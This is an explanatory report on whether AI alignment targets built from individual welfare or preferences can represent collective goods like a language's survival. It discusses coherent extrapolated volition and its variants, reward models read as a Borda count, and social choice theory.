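# Can AI alignment targets built from individual welfare or preferences represent the goods of a whole civilization?

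## The question and the ideas it needs

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to act as people want them to, or as people have good reason to want. Part of the work is deciding what a system should aim at, and many proposals define that aim by combining what each person wants, or how well each person's life goes. An older line of thought suggests that such an aim is incomplete. *The Public Good as a Social and Cultural Project* (1998) traces, in both conservative and radical politics, the belief that the goods that unite people cannot be reduced to individual interests. The survival of a language is a useful example for testing whether an aim built from individuals can represent such goods.

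In a hypothetical case, a small community speaks a language found nowhere else. One household after another, parents decide to raise their children in the country's majority language. The children do better at school, find work more easily, and can still talk with their bilingual grandparents. With everything counted, including any pleasure people took in the old language, each person ends up slightly better off than if the parents had chosen otherwise. Nobody forces the parents, and nobody regrets the choice. The language disappears when its last speakers die. Did the world lose anything of value that no individual lost?

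Real cases of language loss are messier than the imagined village. Nowak (2019) reports in *Language Loss and Illocutionary Silencing* that about seven thousand languages are in use today, that nearly half will disappear by the end of the century, and that the social conditions behind such losses are unlikely to have come about justly. A linguist with ten years of fieldwork among endangered-language communities writes on OUPblog that these communities feel the loss deeply, though some last speakers regard the shift as progress and do not want their children to speak the old language. So the imagined villagers' attitude does occur, but their unanimity is invented. The example deliberately leaves out the injustice and the grief because either would mean that some individual had lost something, and the puzzle would disappear.

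### What goes into a target

An alignment target is what designers intend an AI system to pursue or respect, as distinct from the technique that makes the system do so. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) makes a related distinction between the properties a system ought to have and the object that ought to have them, and argues that researchers who seem to disagree about alignment often have different objects in mind. This report's question is about the target, because even a flawless technique would not make a system pursue goods that the target leaves out.

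In much of the safety literature, the alignment target is people's preferences, which a system infers from behaviour or feedback and then optimizes (*Constructive Alignment*, 2026). *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and finds that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79% never defined values. It also reports that most of the papers looked for values in individual interactions and few looked in communities or cultures. This last finding is unreliable, because the annotators agreed on only about 61% of the papers, hardly more than would be expected by chance. The sample was also built from four much-cited papers, including one on reinforcement learning from human preferences and two on training language models with human feedback, so it probably leans towards preference-based work. However,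 the annotators agreed much more often (about 86%) on whether a paper used preferences as a stand-in for values, and the 82% figure fits what other critics of the field describe.

Aggregation means combining many individuals' preferences or welfare levels into one ranking or score. A social welfare function is a rule that gives each state of the world a score or rank for society as a whole. The most familiar kind is a weighted sum:

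$$V(x) = w_1 W_1(x) + w_2 W_2(x) + \dots + w_n W_n(x)$$

Here $x$ is a state of the world, $W_i(x)$ is how well off person $i$ is in it, and the weights $w_i$ set how much each person counts. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the most ambitious version of the idea, a single powerful AI that infers the preferences of all humans, estimates humanity's social welfare function from them and optimizes the estimate. They reject it, mainly because they think it is theoretically fraught, computationally infeasible and politically dangerous. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, rejects aggregated preferences because what people want, even when it is coherent and locally legitimate, often drives societies towards collapse. The problem in the village is somewhat different, since nobody there has foolish preferences and the sum is easy to calculate.

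Welfarism is the view that how good a state of the world is depends only on how well off the individuals in it are. It is a claim about value, whereas a social welfare function is only a scoring rule, which could also include factors other than welfare. A holistic good, if there are any, is a good of a group, culture or history whose value is not the sum of what it does for individuals. This is narrower than the economist's notion of a public good. A sea wall protects everyone behind it at once, but its value may be no more than the safety it brings to each of them. A holistic good can still depend on people to exist. A living language needs speakers, but it would be a holistic good if its value were more than its benefit to them.

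### Preference and welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses a Vermeer painting to distinguish welfare from other kinds of value. The painting's serenity is a kind of goodness, but it is not good *for* the painting. Looking at the painting may be good for us, but our looking is distinct from its serenity. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Defenders of an "objective list" say that goods such as knowledge or friendship make a life better and can't be reduced to pleasure or getting what one wants.

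A preference ranks one state of the world above another, and it can be about anything. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which someone talks to a sick stranger on a train and comes to want the stranger cured. The stranger recovers, and the two never meet again. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes the person who wanted it better off. Desire theorists, who hold that welfare is getting what one wants, have to explain why it doesn't.

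Barrett repairs the desire theory by distinguishing four parts of a desire: who has it, what it is for, how strong it is, and for whose sake the person has it. Only desires that a person has for his or her own sake bear on that person's welfare. Barrett allows that some desires are for nobody's sake in particular, such as the wish that beauty should exist in the world. A grandmother in the village could want the language to survive because she enjoys its jokes, because she thinks her granddaughter will be happier knowing it, or for nobody's sake in particular. All three are her preferences, but on Barrett's account only the first concerns her own welfare. Not every philosopher accepts this repair. Those who reject desire theories altogether don't need it, but they too can grant that people want things that don't benefit them.

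Economists blurred the difference for practical reasons. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so, according to the encyclopedia, they came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices. Alignment research adopted much of this approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues restore the distinction by separating *welfare preferences*, which concern a person's own welfare, from *all-things-considered preferences*, which include moral and social concerns. They distinguish both from *elicited preferences*, which are whatever a given alignment method collects. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes, their answers are decent evidence that they would enjoy it but poor evidence of whether they think, all things considered, that the chatbot should produce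 them.

The gap is even wider for the language. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, raters compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless. A person may care a great deal about the survival of a language without this appearing in the data, because nobody asked them about it.

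### Three ways into a target

A good can enter a target as part of someone's welfare. Nowak gives probably the most careful account of how a language might enter this way. He argues that some things people do with words depend on the history and sound of those particular words. A bilingual speaker can state the same facts in the majority language, but once the other speakers of her own language are gone, she can no longer tell an old joke or story as that joke or story, because no one is left to catch what her choice of words conveys. His extreme case is Amadeo García García, the last surviving speaker of Taushiro. Nowak counts this loss as a harm to speakers, who have a basic interest in being full members of a speech community.

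A welfarist can accept all of that and subtract the harm from each villager's score. The scores in the village example already include this harm, and everyone is still better off. (The children seem hardly to suffer it, since they are native speakers of a language with plenty of other speakers.) So a target that counts only welfare ranks the outcome without the language above the outcome with it, whichever theory of welfare is correct, as long as each person is better off on balance under that theory. Nowak also doesn't claim that people should preserve languages whatever the sacrifice.

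Nowak includes past speakers among those who lose when a language disappears. He cites a poem in which Pushkin predicted that his fame would last wherever people spoke the languages of Russia, a hope that would fail if Russian died out. If the villagers' ancestors had such hopes, and if the dead still have interests, then some individuals did lose something. The example works only if we assume that the ancestors never thought about whether their language would survive, or that nothing can now go better or worse for them.

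The language can also count in the target because someone prefers that it survive. The sum has the same form, but $W_i(x)$ is replaced by $U_i(x)$, a measure of what each person prefers, which can depend on any feature of the world. In the village as described this changes nothing, because nobody there wants the language to continue. If one old man wanted it to outlive him, for nobody's sake, its survival would change the score without changing anyone's welfare, at least on Barrett's view. The size of the change would depend on how strongly he feels, how much weight he gets and how many neighbours want something else. The language therefore counts only as long as somebody cares about it, unless the target also includes the wishes of the dead.

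A target that covered all of humanity would do somewhat better, because it would include linguists and strangers who like knowing that such languages exist. Some proposals also look beyond the wishes people actually have. Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, for instance, is that an AI should do what humanity would agree in wanting if people knew more and had reflected further. No one knows whether the villagers would then want their language back.

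Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preference models handle collective goods badly. A ranking records that someone prefers one outcome to another but not why, and it turns a shared practice, like bowing in greeting, into a private payoff. They concede, though, that such models can technically include preferences about other people and about norms. In the village's case, this concession matters more than the criticism, because it means the models can include preferences about a language, though only if someone has them.

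The remaining way is to give the language a holistic term, a part of the target with weight of its own, whatever individuals want or feel:

$$V(x) = w_1 W_1(x) + \dots + w_n W_n(x) + h\,L(x)$$

$L(x)$ equals 1 if the language is alive and 0 if it is not, and $h$ is a positive number that somebody has to choose. This target counts the death of the language as a loss even though no villager is worse off. If $h$ is small, the villagers' gains outweigh that loss, and the parents' choice still counts as an improvement. If $h$ is large, the target ranks the state in which everyone is worse off as the better one. That breaks the Pareto principle, the rule that if everyone is better off in one state than in another, the first is better.

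Some philosophers ask whether a group can itself have well-being, a debate the encyclopedia mentions briefly. If the village could have well-being, the death of its language might reduce the village's own welfare. The definitions used here would still require a holistic term for that loss, since it would not be part of any person's welfare.

### Two questions and a doubt

The village raises a structural question and a question of legitimacy, which are easy to confuse. The structural question is whether aggregation inherently leaves out goods of this kind, even when it is done well. If each person is exactly as well off in two worlds, but the language is alive in only one, a rule that considers only welfare levels must rank the worlds equally because it receives the same numbers from both. Changing the weights or replacing the sum with another formula would not help. The answer is less clear-cut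 for preferences, since the two worlds can get different scores if even one person cares which of them is real.

The question of legitimacy is whether anyone may add what aggregation leaves out. Whoever sets $h$ above zero gives weight to something that the villagers, the people most affected, knowingly decided they could do without. This invites the old charges of paternalism (overriding a person's choice for their own good) and perfectionism (using public power to promote what is valuable even if those affected do not value it). One can consistently hold that aggregation misses something real and that no developer or government has the standing to correct for it.

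Many people will doubt that there is anything to miss. According to Joseph Raz's "humanistic principle", which the encyclopedia quotes when it introduces welfarism, the goodness or badness of anything comes from its actual or possible contribution to human life and its quality. On this view, the language was good because of what it did for people, and there was no reason to regret losing it once the alternative did more for them. The doubter can also explain why the example still makes readers uneasy. Actual languages tend to die among poor and powerless people, often after mistreatment, and readers may be unable to imagine the case without those conditions. Nowak's own argument partly supports the doubter. He insists that there would be much to lament even if equality and the minority culture were secure, but he describes the loss in terms of speakers' interests.

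On the other side, Charles Taylor argued in a 1990 article that some goods are irreducibly social, a claim that *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social* treats as representative of his whole philosophy. The encyclopedia asks readers to imagine a world that contains a single Vermeer and nobody to see it, and many would say that this world is better than an empty one. A follower of Raz might answer that the painting could enrich a life, which is perhaps why the principle mentions possible contributions. Outside philosophy, Sprachlog's *Till death do us part* takes up the same dispute with a blogger who held that most local languages die because people choose to stop speaking them, and that the truths humans value survive in stories that can be told in any language. It replies that the blogger assumes, without argument, that a language has no value beyond the information people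 use it to express.

I doubt that the village example can settle whether holistic goods exist, but the structural question can be answered without settling that. We can work out which features of the world a given target can register without deciding whether the others have any value, just as we can establish that a bathroom scale does not measure height without deciding whether height matters. The question of legitimacy depends more on whether holistic goods exist. If there are none, giving weight to one is a mistake, and if there are some, it is still unclear who may decide which they are.

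Several kinds of evidence bear on this question. The texts of actual proposals show what each was meant to count, though not what a working system would do. Theorems show what follows from a set of conditions, but not whether anyone should accept those conditions. Philosophical arguments can test whether the idea of a holistic good is coherent, but they rely on intuitions that not everyone shares. Surveys that ask what people would pay for things they will never see can detect preferences that reach beyond the respondents' own lives, but not a value that nobody holds. Experiments with public input show what a particular procedure picks up from particular participants. Court cases and public offices show how institutions have handled a culture's claims against its own members, or spoken for those who cannot speak, though a workable practice isn't necessarily right. Calculations under moral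 uncertainty, where one has to act without knowing which moral theory is correct, show how much a theory that includes holistic goods would affect a decision at a given level of confidence in that theory, but they don't establish what that level should be.

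## What coherent extrapolated volition takes from individuals and from humanity as a whole

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) goes beyond what people want now, so the villagers' lack of regret doesn't settle how their language would count. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a future AI far more capable than any human. He warned that the essay described what he wanted, not how to build it, and that his thinking was changing as he wrote.

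### From a wish to a volition

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two closed boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him.

Working out what Fred would want if he knew better is a simple case of extrapolation. The definition of CEV carries the same step much further, for everyone at once, in eight clauses:

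- *Knew more.* Once Fred knows where the diamond is, he asks for box B.
- *Thought faster.* Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought he would see a simpler way and prefer it. Yudkowsky stretches this clause to cover thinking smarter as well.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred in him he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition.
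- *Had grown up farther together.* The AI models people's influence on one another, because nobody forms their wishes alone in a padded cell.
- *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges.* If the AI can't predict what humanity will decide, it leaves the options open.
- *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere.* The AI acts on wishes that people's volitions share, by a measure that isn't a simple majority vote.
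- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* Only desires that a person would want included count towards that person's volition.
- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The procedure can rewrite itself, or replace itself with something else entirely.

Under these clauses, the village parents might want their language back if they knew what linguists know about it, or had spent time with the grandchildren of people who lost their own. They might also conclude, with much better information, that they were right to give it up.

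Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be a poor guide, which he admits are ad hoc categories. *Spread* is unpredictability. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with someone who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is today. The person would readily agree with a short-distance volition, need a long education before a medium-distance one seemed obvious, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

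Suppose a mother in the village learns that her grandson will one day want to read his great-grandmother's letters, and she immediately says she should have taught him the language. That volition is at short distance. If she would come to treasure the grammar for its own sake, but only after years of study, the volition is at medium distance. If she would treasure it in half of her plausible futures and be relieved to be rid of the language in the other half, her volition has a lot of spread. If she would resent both losing the language and having to speak it, her volition is muddled.

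### How much agreement is enough

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, when those volitions are clear and predictable on the point and no strong disagreement counters them. Coherence increases as more people agree and as they feel more strongly or hold a firmer philosophy. It decreases as more people object, though muddled objections reduce it less. In his example, a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

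The essay gives no formula. Purely as an illustration, we could multiply each side's share by its strength on a scale of ten and then halve the result for muddle:

$$0.60 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.6 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 0.10 \times 8 = 0.8$$

Suppose 60% of humanity would vaguely like everyone to share a language and haven't thought about what would happen to other languages, while 10% firmly want small languages to survive. The 10% could stop the AI from promoting a single world language. A village with its own language is a tiny fraction of humanity, so most of the 10% would have to come from elsewhere. Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create, so the 10% could block the majority without getting the AI to preserve small languages.

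He also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The consensus required falls as the range of futures people want to avoid narrows, and rises as the range they want to reach narrows. Distance and spread also weaken the case for bringing something about faster than the case for preventing it. In his example, our very distant future selves will probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

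This may not protect the language, even though it also exists now and our descendants may value it for reasons we can't grasp. Unlike a cheesecake, which survives if everyone leaves it alone, a language survives only if adults keep speaking it to children. Nobody in the village is destroying the language. The futures in which it lives are a narrow range compared with all those in which it doesn't, so by Yudkowsky's measure keeping it alive counts as steering and needs broad agreement. If a government were punishing children for speaking the language, stopping the government would count as prevention, and a much weaker consensus might be enough.

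The convergence clause supports a middle course for the language. If nobody can predict what humanity will eventually want for its small languages, the AI should keep the options open, and one option is lost when the last speaker dies. Good recordings, dictionaries and lessons would keep revival possible without requiring anything of parents. But they wouldn't keep the language alive in the meantime, and Nowak's last speaker would still have nobody to tell the old joke to.

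Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky says he had confused the *initial dynamic* with a "Nice Place to Live". The initial dynamic is the procedure that the AI runs first, and it exists only to ask what arrangement humanity wants. A Nice Place to Live is an arrangement that people might want to live under, and he now assigns the rules about coherence and influence to it. A starting procedure that required compromise on everything would be very hard to leave, since people would have to compromise even on how to get rid of it. The rules may still appear in the initial dynamic if they don't create that kind of inertia. But the committed 10% would be sure of their power to block only if humanity's extrapolated volition gave it to them.

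### Why the starting point is collective

An AI could instead fulfill each person's extrapolated wish separately. Yudkowsky accepts that this might be a good place to end up but thinks it would be a bad place to start. He calls the choice a "one-way hatch" because pooled volitions could decide to hand everything over to individuals, but separate volitions couldn't decide to pool. His argument rests on caution and doesn't depend on humanity having a mind of its own. He says he would start with individuals if the hatch opened the other way.

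Yudkowsky's hatch from collective to individual volitions is one-way partly because of how he sets up the alternative. Designers could keep everyone's volition separate and add a rule that pooling begins once nine-tenths of people's volitions favor it. Yudkowsky could answer that this is already a collective rule, which the designers have fixed before anyone could object. That seems right, but it means the two starting points differ less than the image of a hatch suggests. The switch to individual volitions isn't guaranteed either. Yudkowsky concedes that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and such a majority would have little reason to dissolve itself. A later switch would also change only the procedure, so it wouldn't bring back a language whose last speakers had died during the collective stage.

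He bases his claim about the hatch on the rules that individual wishes would require. If each person gets an individual wish, some rule has to determine where one person's wishes end and another's begin, and who counts as a person. Separate volitions have no way to change those rules, so the programmers would have to get them right the first time. In the village, a mother may want her son to grow up speaking the old language, while his extrapolated wish may be not to, and a rule has to settle whose wish governs his childhood.

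But a collective procedure also needs a first rule for combining volitions, and that rule may determine which later rules humanity can reach. Yudkowsky grants that different starting points might lead to different stable endpoints, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere nice. A small community has more reason to care which endpoint is reached, because its language could exist at one and not at another, even if both are nice for nearly everyone.

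His other reason concerns infants. He argues that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an ordinary human adult, and that this idea comes only from genes and parents. An AI that extrapolated the infant's volition alone might produce a kind of super-infant that doesn't want what the rest of us would call rescue. If the AI pooled everyone's volitions, the large majority who want infants to have a human childhood could insist on it. A rule about guardians might do the same without pooling, although designers would have to write that rule too. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the majority would be right, and he imagines a later civilization asking why anyone presumed to judge the infants' choice.

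I find the case of infants the most persuasive of his reasons, at least for looking beyond the individual whose future is at stake. It also applies directly to languages. An infant girl doesn't prefer one mother tongue to another, so only other people can wish for her to grow up speaking her grandmother's language, and an AI that consulted only the girl might never discover that wish.

### Where the collective comes in

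Yudkowsky suggests that most people's extrapolated volitions may include a wish for some forces in the world that "do not derive strictly from individual volitions", since people have always affected one another without consent. He is guessing at what 95% of individuals would want, not endorsing holistic goods. The forces would be in the world because those individuals wanted them.

He also says that the AI would be estimating the volition of a population rather than of any one person. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposition, without modelling anyone closely enough to say who would agree. Its solution might not match any individual's best decision. Humanity's volition can still depend only on the volitions of individuals, in much the same way that an election result depends only on the voters, even if a forecaster can predict it precisely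 without knowing how any particular person will vote.

The clause about growing up together changes more. In a real village, a parent may reasonably see no point in raising one child in a language that no other child speaks. An AI that extrapolated each parent separately might find only this judgement in every household, while one that modelled the parents together might find that each would keep the language if the others did. A shared practice can therefore affect the outcome by changing what people want, or by revealing wants that make sense only when others share them, but it has no weight apart from those wants.

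Yudkowsky acknowledges that whatever a person says we should care about, a human brain produced the statement. He applies the point to inalienable rights, which many people think hold whatever anyone believes. An AI has to ask the people who perceive such a right, because it can't find the right recorded anywhere else. It would likewise have to ask people about any value that a language has in itself.

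Someone who believes in holistic goods might reply that well-informed people would recognise them. If so, CEV would include them as long as enough people agreed. CEV leaves out a holistic good only if the good is real and humanity, after all that learning and reflection, still wouldn't care about it coherently. Whether that can happen depends on what value is. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a site that explains alignment ideas, pairs CEV with the theory that what is right, for a given speaker, is what an idealized version of that speaker would want. If that theory is correct, something that no idealized person would want isn't a good. Anyone who thinks a language could be worth keeping even if every idealized person were indifferent to it has to reject the theory, and then has a reason to think CEV incomplete.

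### Later versions

Arbital limits the extrapolation to humans who exist now and has the AI act only to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things. Nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips. They wouldn't agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should leave toppings alone. The village language could be either kind of case, since people might well agree that nobody should suppress it but disagree about whether anyone should keep it going.

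Arbital's summary also omits the clause about growing up together, but LessWrong's wiki page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last revised in April 2026, keeps it. Without that clause, it might be harder to identify the parents who would each keep the language if the others did.

In this version, a determined minority can still block some outcomes. Arbital's example is animal cruelty. Hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. However, a note from 2023 accepts Thomas Cederborg's warning that one way of setting up the bargaining would give malicious minorities far too much power. People who want to preserve the language are in a weaker position than people who want to protect animals, because the villagers do gain from the change. Arbital also argues that people who care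 about animals should have to use part of their share of influence to protect them, since others may not consider it just to build the protection in. By the same reasoning, anyone who wanted the language to survive would have less influence left for everything else. A holistic term would not require its supporters to give up influence in this way.

Arbital's version of coherent extrapolated volition includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI among the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, but excludes mammals, other intelligent species and the dead. The dead can still count if living people would, on reflection, want them to, so the hopes of the villagers' ancestors for their language would matter only on that condition. As a starting point, "the people who are still alive" is a simple boundary to agree on, and the dead cannot object to it. A reader's comment on the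 page disputes that the boundary is obvious. Someone else could argue for weighting people by their current influence, or for counting everyone who has ever lived. In the latter case, most of the people with a direct stake in the village language might be people who spoke it.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to extrapolation itself. His *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) retells the story of Fred and Steve with a marriage in place of the murder. Fred wants to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy, but he believes sex appeal is a bad reason to marry and hopes to outgrow lust. His extrapolated volition therefore doesn't include marrying her. Goertzel would be extremely wary of any being that treated him like this, and he thinks part of what makes Fred human is finding out such things for himself.

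His alternative combines the goals and beliefs people have now. It looks for a single set of goals and beliefs $G$ that is consistent, compact, well supported by evidence, and similar on average to the sets $G_i$ that people actually hold. He leaves open how to balance these criteria. In one weighted version, the best $G$ would have the highest value of

$$a\,\text{consistency}(G) + b\,\text{compactness}(G) + c\,\text{evidence}(G) + \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{similarity}(G, G_i)$$

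The first three terms measure features of the summary itself, so this formula does contain something other than individuals. But compactness counts against the language, because a short summary of what eight billion people want is unlikely to mention one village. The averaging doesn't help either, since mentioning the village would bring the summary closer to only a few people's goals. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, Goertzel explained in 2012 that he meant a creative blend of different values, not an average. A blend might include the language, but only if somebody wants it now, and nobody in the village does.

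Goertzel has some evidence for his worry about extrapolation. When he used a reasoning program to repair an inconsistent set of beliefs one step at a time, the result was sometimes very far from the original set, even when there was a consistent set close to it. He concedes that this isn't quite the same as CEV, but it suggests that if extrapolated villagers wanted their language back, the wish might come from the order of the steps rather than from the villagers themselves. His own method has the opposite problem. As a commenter on *A review of proposals toward safe AI* pointed out, it takes people's desires to kill outsiders as they are. Nothing in the method removes this hatred, but the commenter's conclusion that it would therefore destroy the world seems too quick, because the outsiders' goals go into the average as well.

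Novikov (2022), in *Humanity as an entity*, instead treats humanity as a single agent. In this rough draft, an AI takes in all of humanity's contradictory drives and works out what it wants, much as a person does. When the drives conflict, it uses its model of human values to judge how people would want to resolve the conflict, and it stops extrapolating when those values no longer support going further. It may also leave some conflicts unresolved, because people want contradictory things. Novikov admits that the procedure needs some initial rule for handling contradictions, and that the agent's design would affect the outcome.

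Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) comes closest to a collective source of value. A person can want things that none of her neurons wants, and a single agent made out of humanity might likewise want the old language to survive even if no villager does. But it is hard to say why that want would be humanity's and not a product of the design. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg argues that under CEV and similar targets, what "the group" wants depends on an arbitrary rule for combining billions of people into a single agent, and that individuals then have no meaningful influence over wishes that concern them. He would rather give each person influence over whether the AI adopts preferences about that person. Such a rule would protect the village parents from an agent that wanted their children to speak the old language, but it might leave the language unprotected.

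A writer on an alignment forum has defended individuals as the better source on different grounds. Suppose aliens wanted to learn what humans value by studying either people or collective products such as legal codes and internet protocols. A protocol exists so that people with different aims can cooperate, so it reveals little about those aims. Groups also have a motive for spite that individuals mostly lack. If one of a hundred competitors spends 1 unit of energy to make a rival lose 10, the others lose only about 0.1 on average, so the spiteful one falls behind. With only two teams, the same move puts the spiteful team ahead. The writer concludes that the aliens would miss less by studying individuals, but accepts that some important values are collective.

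As advice about where to find information, this is plausible for protocols but less so for languages. Like a protocol, a language lets people with different aims cooperate, but its words and stories also hold a great deal of information about what has mattered to its speakers, and no one speaker knows all of it. Even so, information about past values doesn't by itself make a language valuable now. The aliens could learn a lot from a dead language without finding any reason to revive it.

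The last variant extrapolates the volition of all sentient beings, including animals and possible digital minds. Its supporters compare leaving them out to extrapolating the volition of only men, or only the head of the company that builds the AI. Future beings would be included only once they exist, because if expected beings counted in advance, the AI could create vast numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes and then serve those minds. Including more individuals may matter enormously for animals, but a language isn't sentient and still has no volition to extrapolate. The people who want it to survive would also make up a smaller share of the beings counted.

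### What each version leaves open

The versions differ mainly in whose wishes they use and whether those wishes can change the target later, so the ways a good like the language can become part of the target also vary between versions.

| Version | Welfare | Preference | Holistic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | If people's volitions include it | Yes, if enough volitions cohere | Not at the start, but humanity could add one |
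| Arbital | If people's volitions include it | Yes, for people alive now | Only if their volitions would add one |
| Goertzel | If people's present goals include it | Yes, but compactness counts against minority wishes | No |
| Novikov | If human values include it | Yes, even where wishes conflict | Perhaps, if the single agent wanted one |
| All sentient beings | If any being's volition includes it | Yes, but human wishes have a smaller share | Only if their volitions would add one |

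None of these versions normally counts welfare directly. The harm to speakers who lose their language counts only if somebody, on reflection, would want to prevent it. Arbital makes a small exception for circular preferences, and suggests that if a person's preferences among pizzas run in a circle, an AI might choose the one the person would enjoy most.

Yudkowsky's procedure can rewrite itself, and he guesses that its successor will contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds humanity forever, even if people later change their minds. He refuses to write such a bill himself because he thinks programmers have no business imposing their own values. If extrapolated humanity included the survival of languages in that bill, it would be a holistic term in the full sense. Its weight would no longer depend on anyone's wishes, although it would have been included because enough people, at one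 moment, would have wanted it.

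## Social-choice targets, written constitutions and their critics

Nobody knows how to compute what humanity would want after long reflection. AI laboratories mostly work with the raters' comparisons used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which are much easier to collect. Raters often disagree, so the training has to combine their judgements, and it does so even if no one has deliberately chosen a rule.

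### How training merges judgements

Suppose a parent in the village asks a chatbot which language to speak to a new baby. The model drafts three answers. Answer A recommends the majority language, B recommends both, and C recommends only the village language. Three raters compare the answers in pairs. Two prefer A to B and B to C, while the third prefers B to C and C to A.

Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single score $r$. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

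$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The fitting process selects the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, these scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count would. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that ranks an option by how often voters prefer it to a randomly drawn rival.

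| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (majority language) | – | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |
| B (both) | 1 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 2/3 |
| C (village language) | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 1/6 |

A and B tie because, although two of the three raters put A first, nobody puts B last. Borda rewards broad acceptability. Critics complain that this favours bland options, but here the compromise happens to help the language. If each pair comes up equally often, A and B get equal fitted scores and C's is lower by $\ln 5$, or about 1.6.

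Further training makes high-scoring answers more common. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. If the model used to give the three answers equally often, C falls from one answer in three to one in eleven when $\beta=1$, and to one in fifty-one when $\beta=2$. Yet one rater in three preferred C to A.

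The result also depends on which answers the model drafted. Suppose a fourth answer merely rewords C, and the raters are indifferent between the two versions. B then beats its average rival 7/9 of the time while A stays at 2/3, so B takes the lead even though no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious weakness because language models routinely produce near-duplicates. One remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone then has to decide when two answers count as similar.

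Comparisons also leave out how much people care. The labels would be the same whether the third rater was devoted to the language or only leaned slightly toward it. With one comparison per rater, developers can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between two passionate halves. Two comparisons per rater can be enough under certain conditions.

A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so it can't set each score independently. As a result, a simple reward model can, once fitted, give a lower score to the answer that every rater prefers. This violates a version of the Pareto principle for preferences, even though the target contains no holistic term.

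### Choosing the rule on purpose

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences or judgements into a collective decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should use the theory to decide openly whom to count, what to ask them and how to combine their answers.

Ideally, developers would include the views of everyone the system affects. In practice, they have often recruited raters through crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk. They could instead draw a representative sample, let people elect representatives, or let them delegate their say to someone they trust. They could also train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, then simulate a jury that matches the whole population. This jury could represent people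 the developers never contacted, but only through predictions of their ratings.

The questions put to people should be natural to answer, informative about their values, and usable in training. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically would be natural and usable in training, but would reveal nothing about their values. Asking them to compare two chatbot answers reveals more, but only about matters on which the answers differ.

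Choosing a rule also means giving something up. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule can meet four modest conditions only if one person dictates the result. The rule must accept any set of individual rankings, produce a complete and consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and compare two options only by how people rank those two. Designers usually give up the last condition.

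Other conditions matter more in some settings than others. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, she can pull the average down from 5 to 4, closer to her own view, but the median stays at 6 whatever she reports. Conitzer and colleagues also question whether every rater should have equal weight, since some may be more experienced. Designers could likewise give extra weight to speakers of a small language. This would achieve nothing in the village, because the speakers don't want the language to continue.

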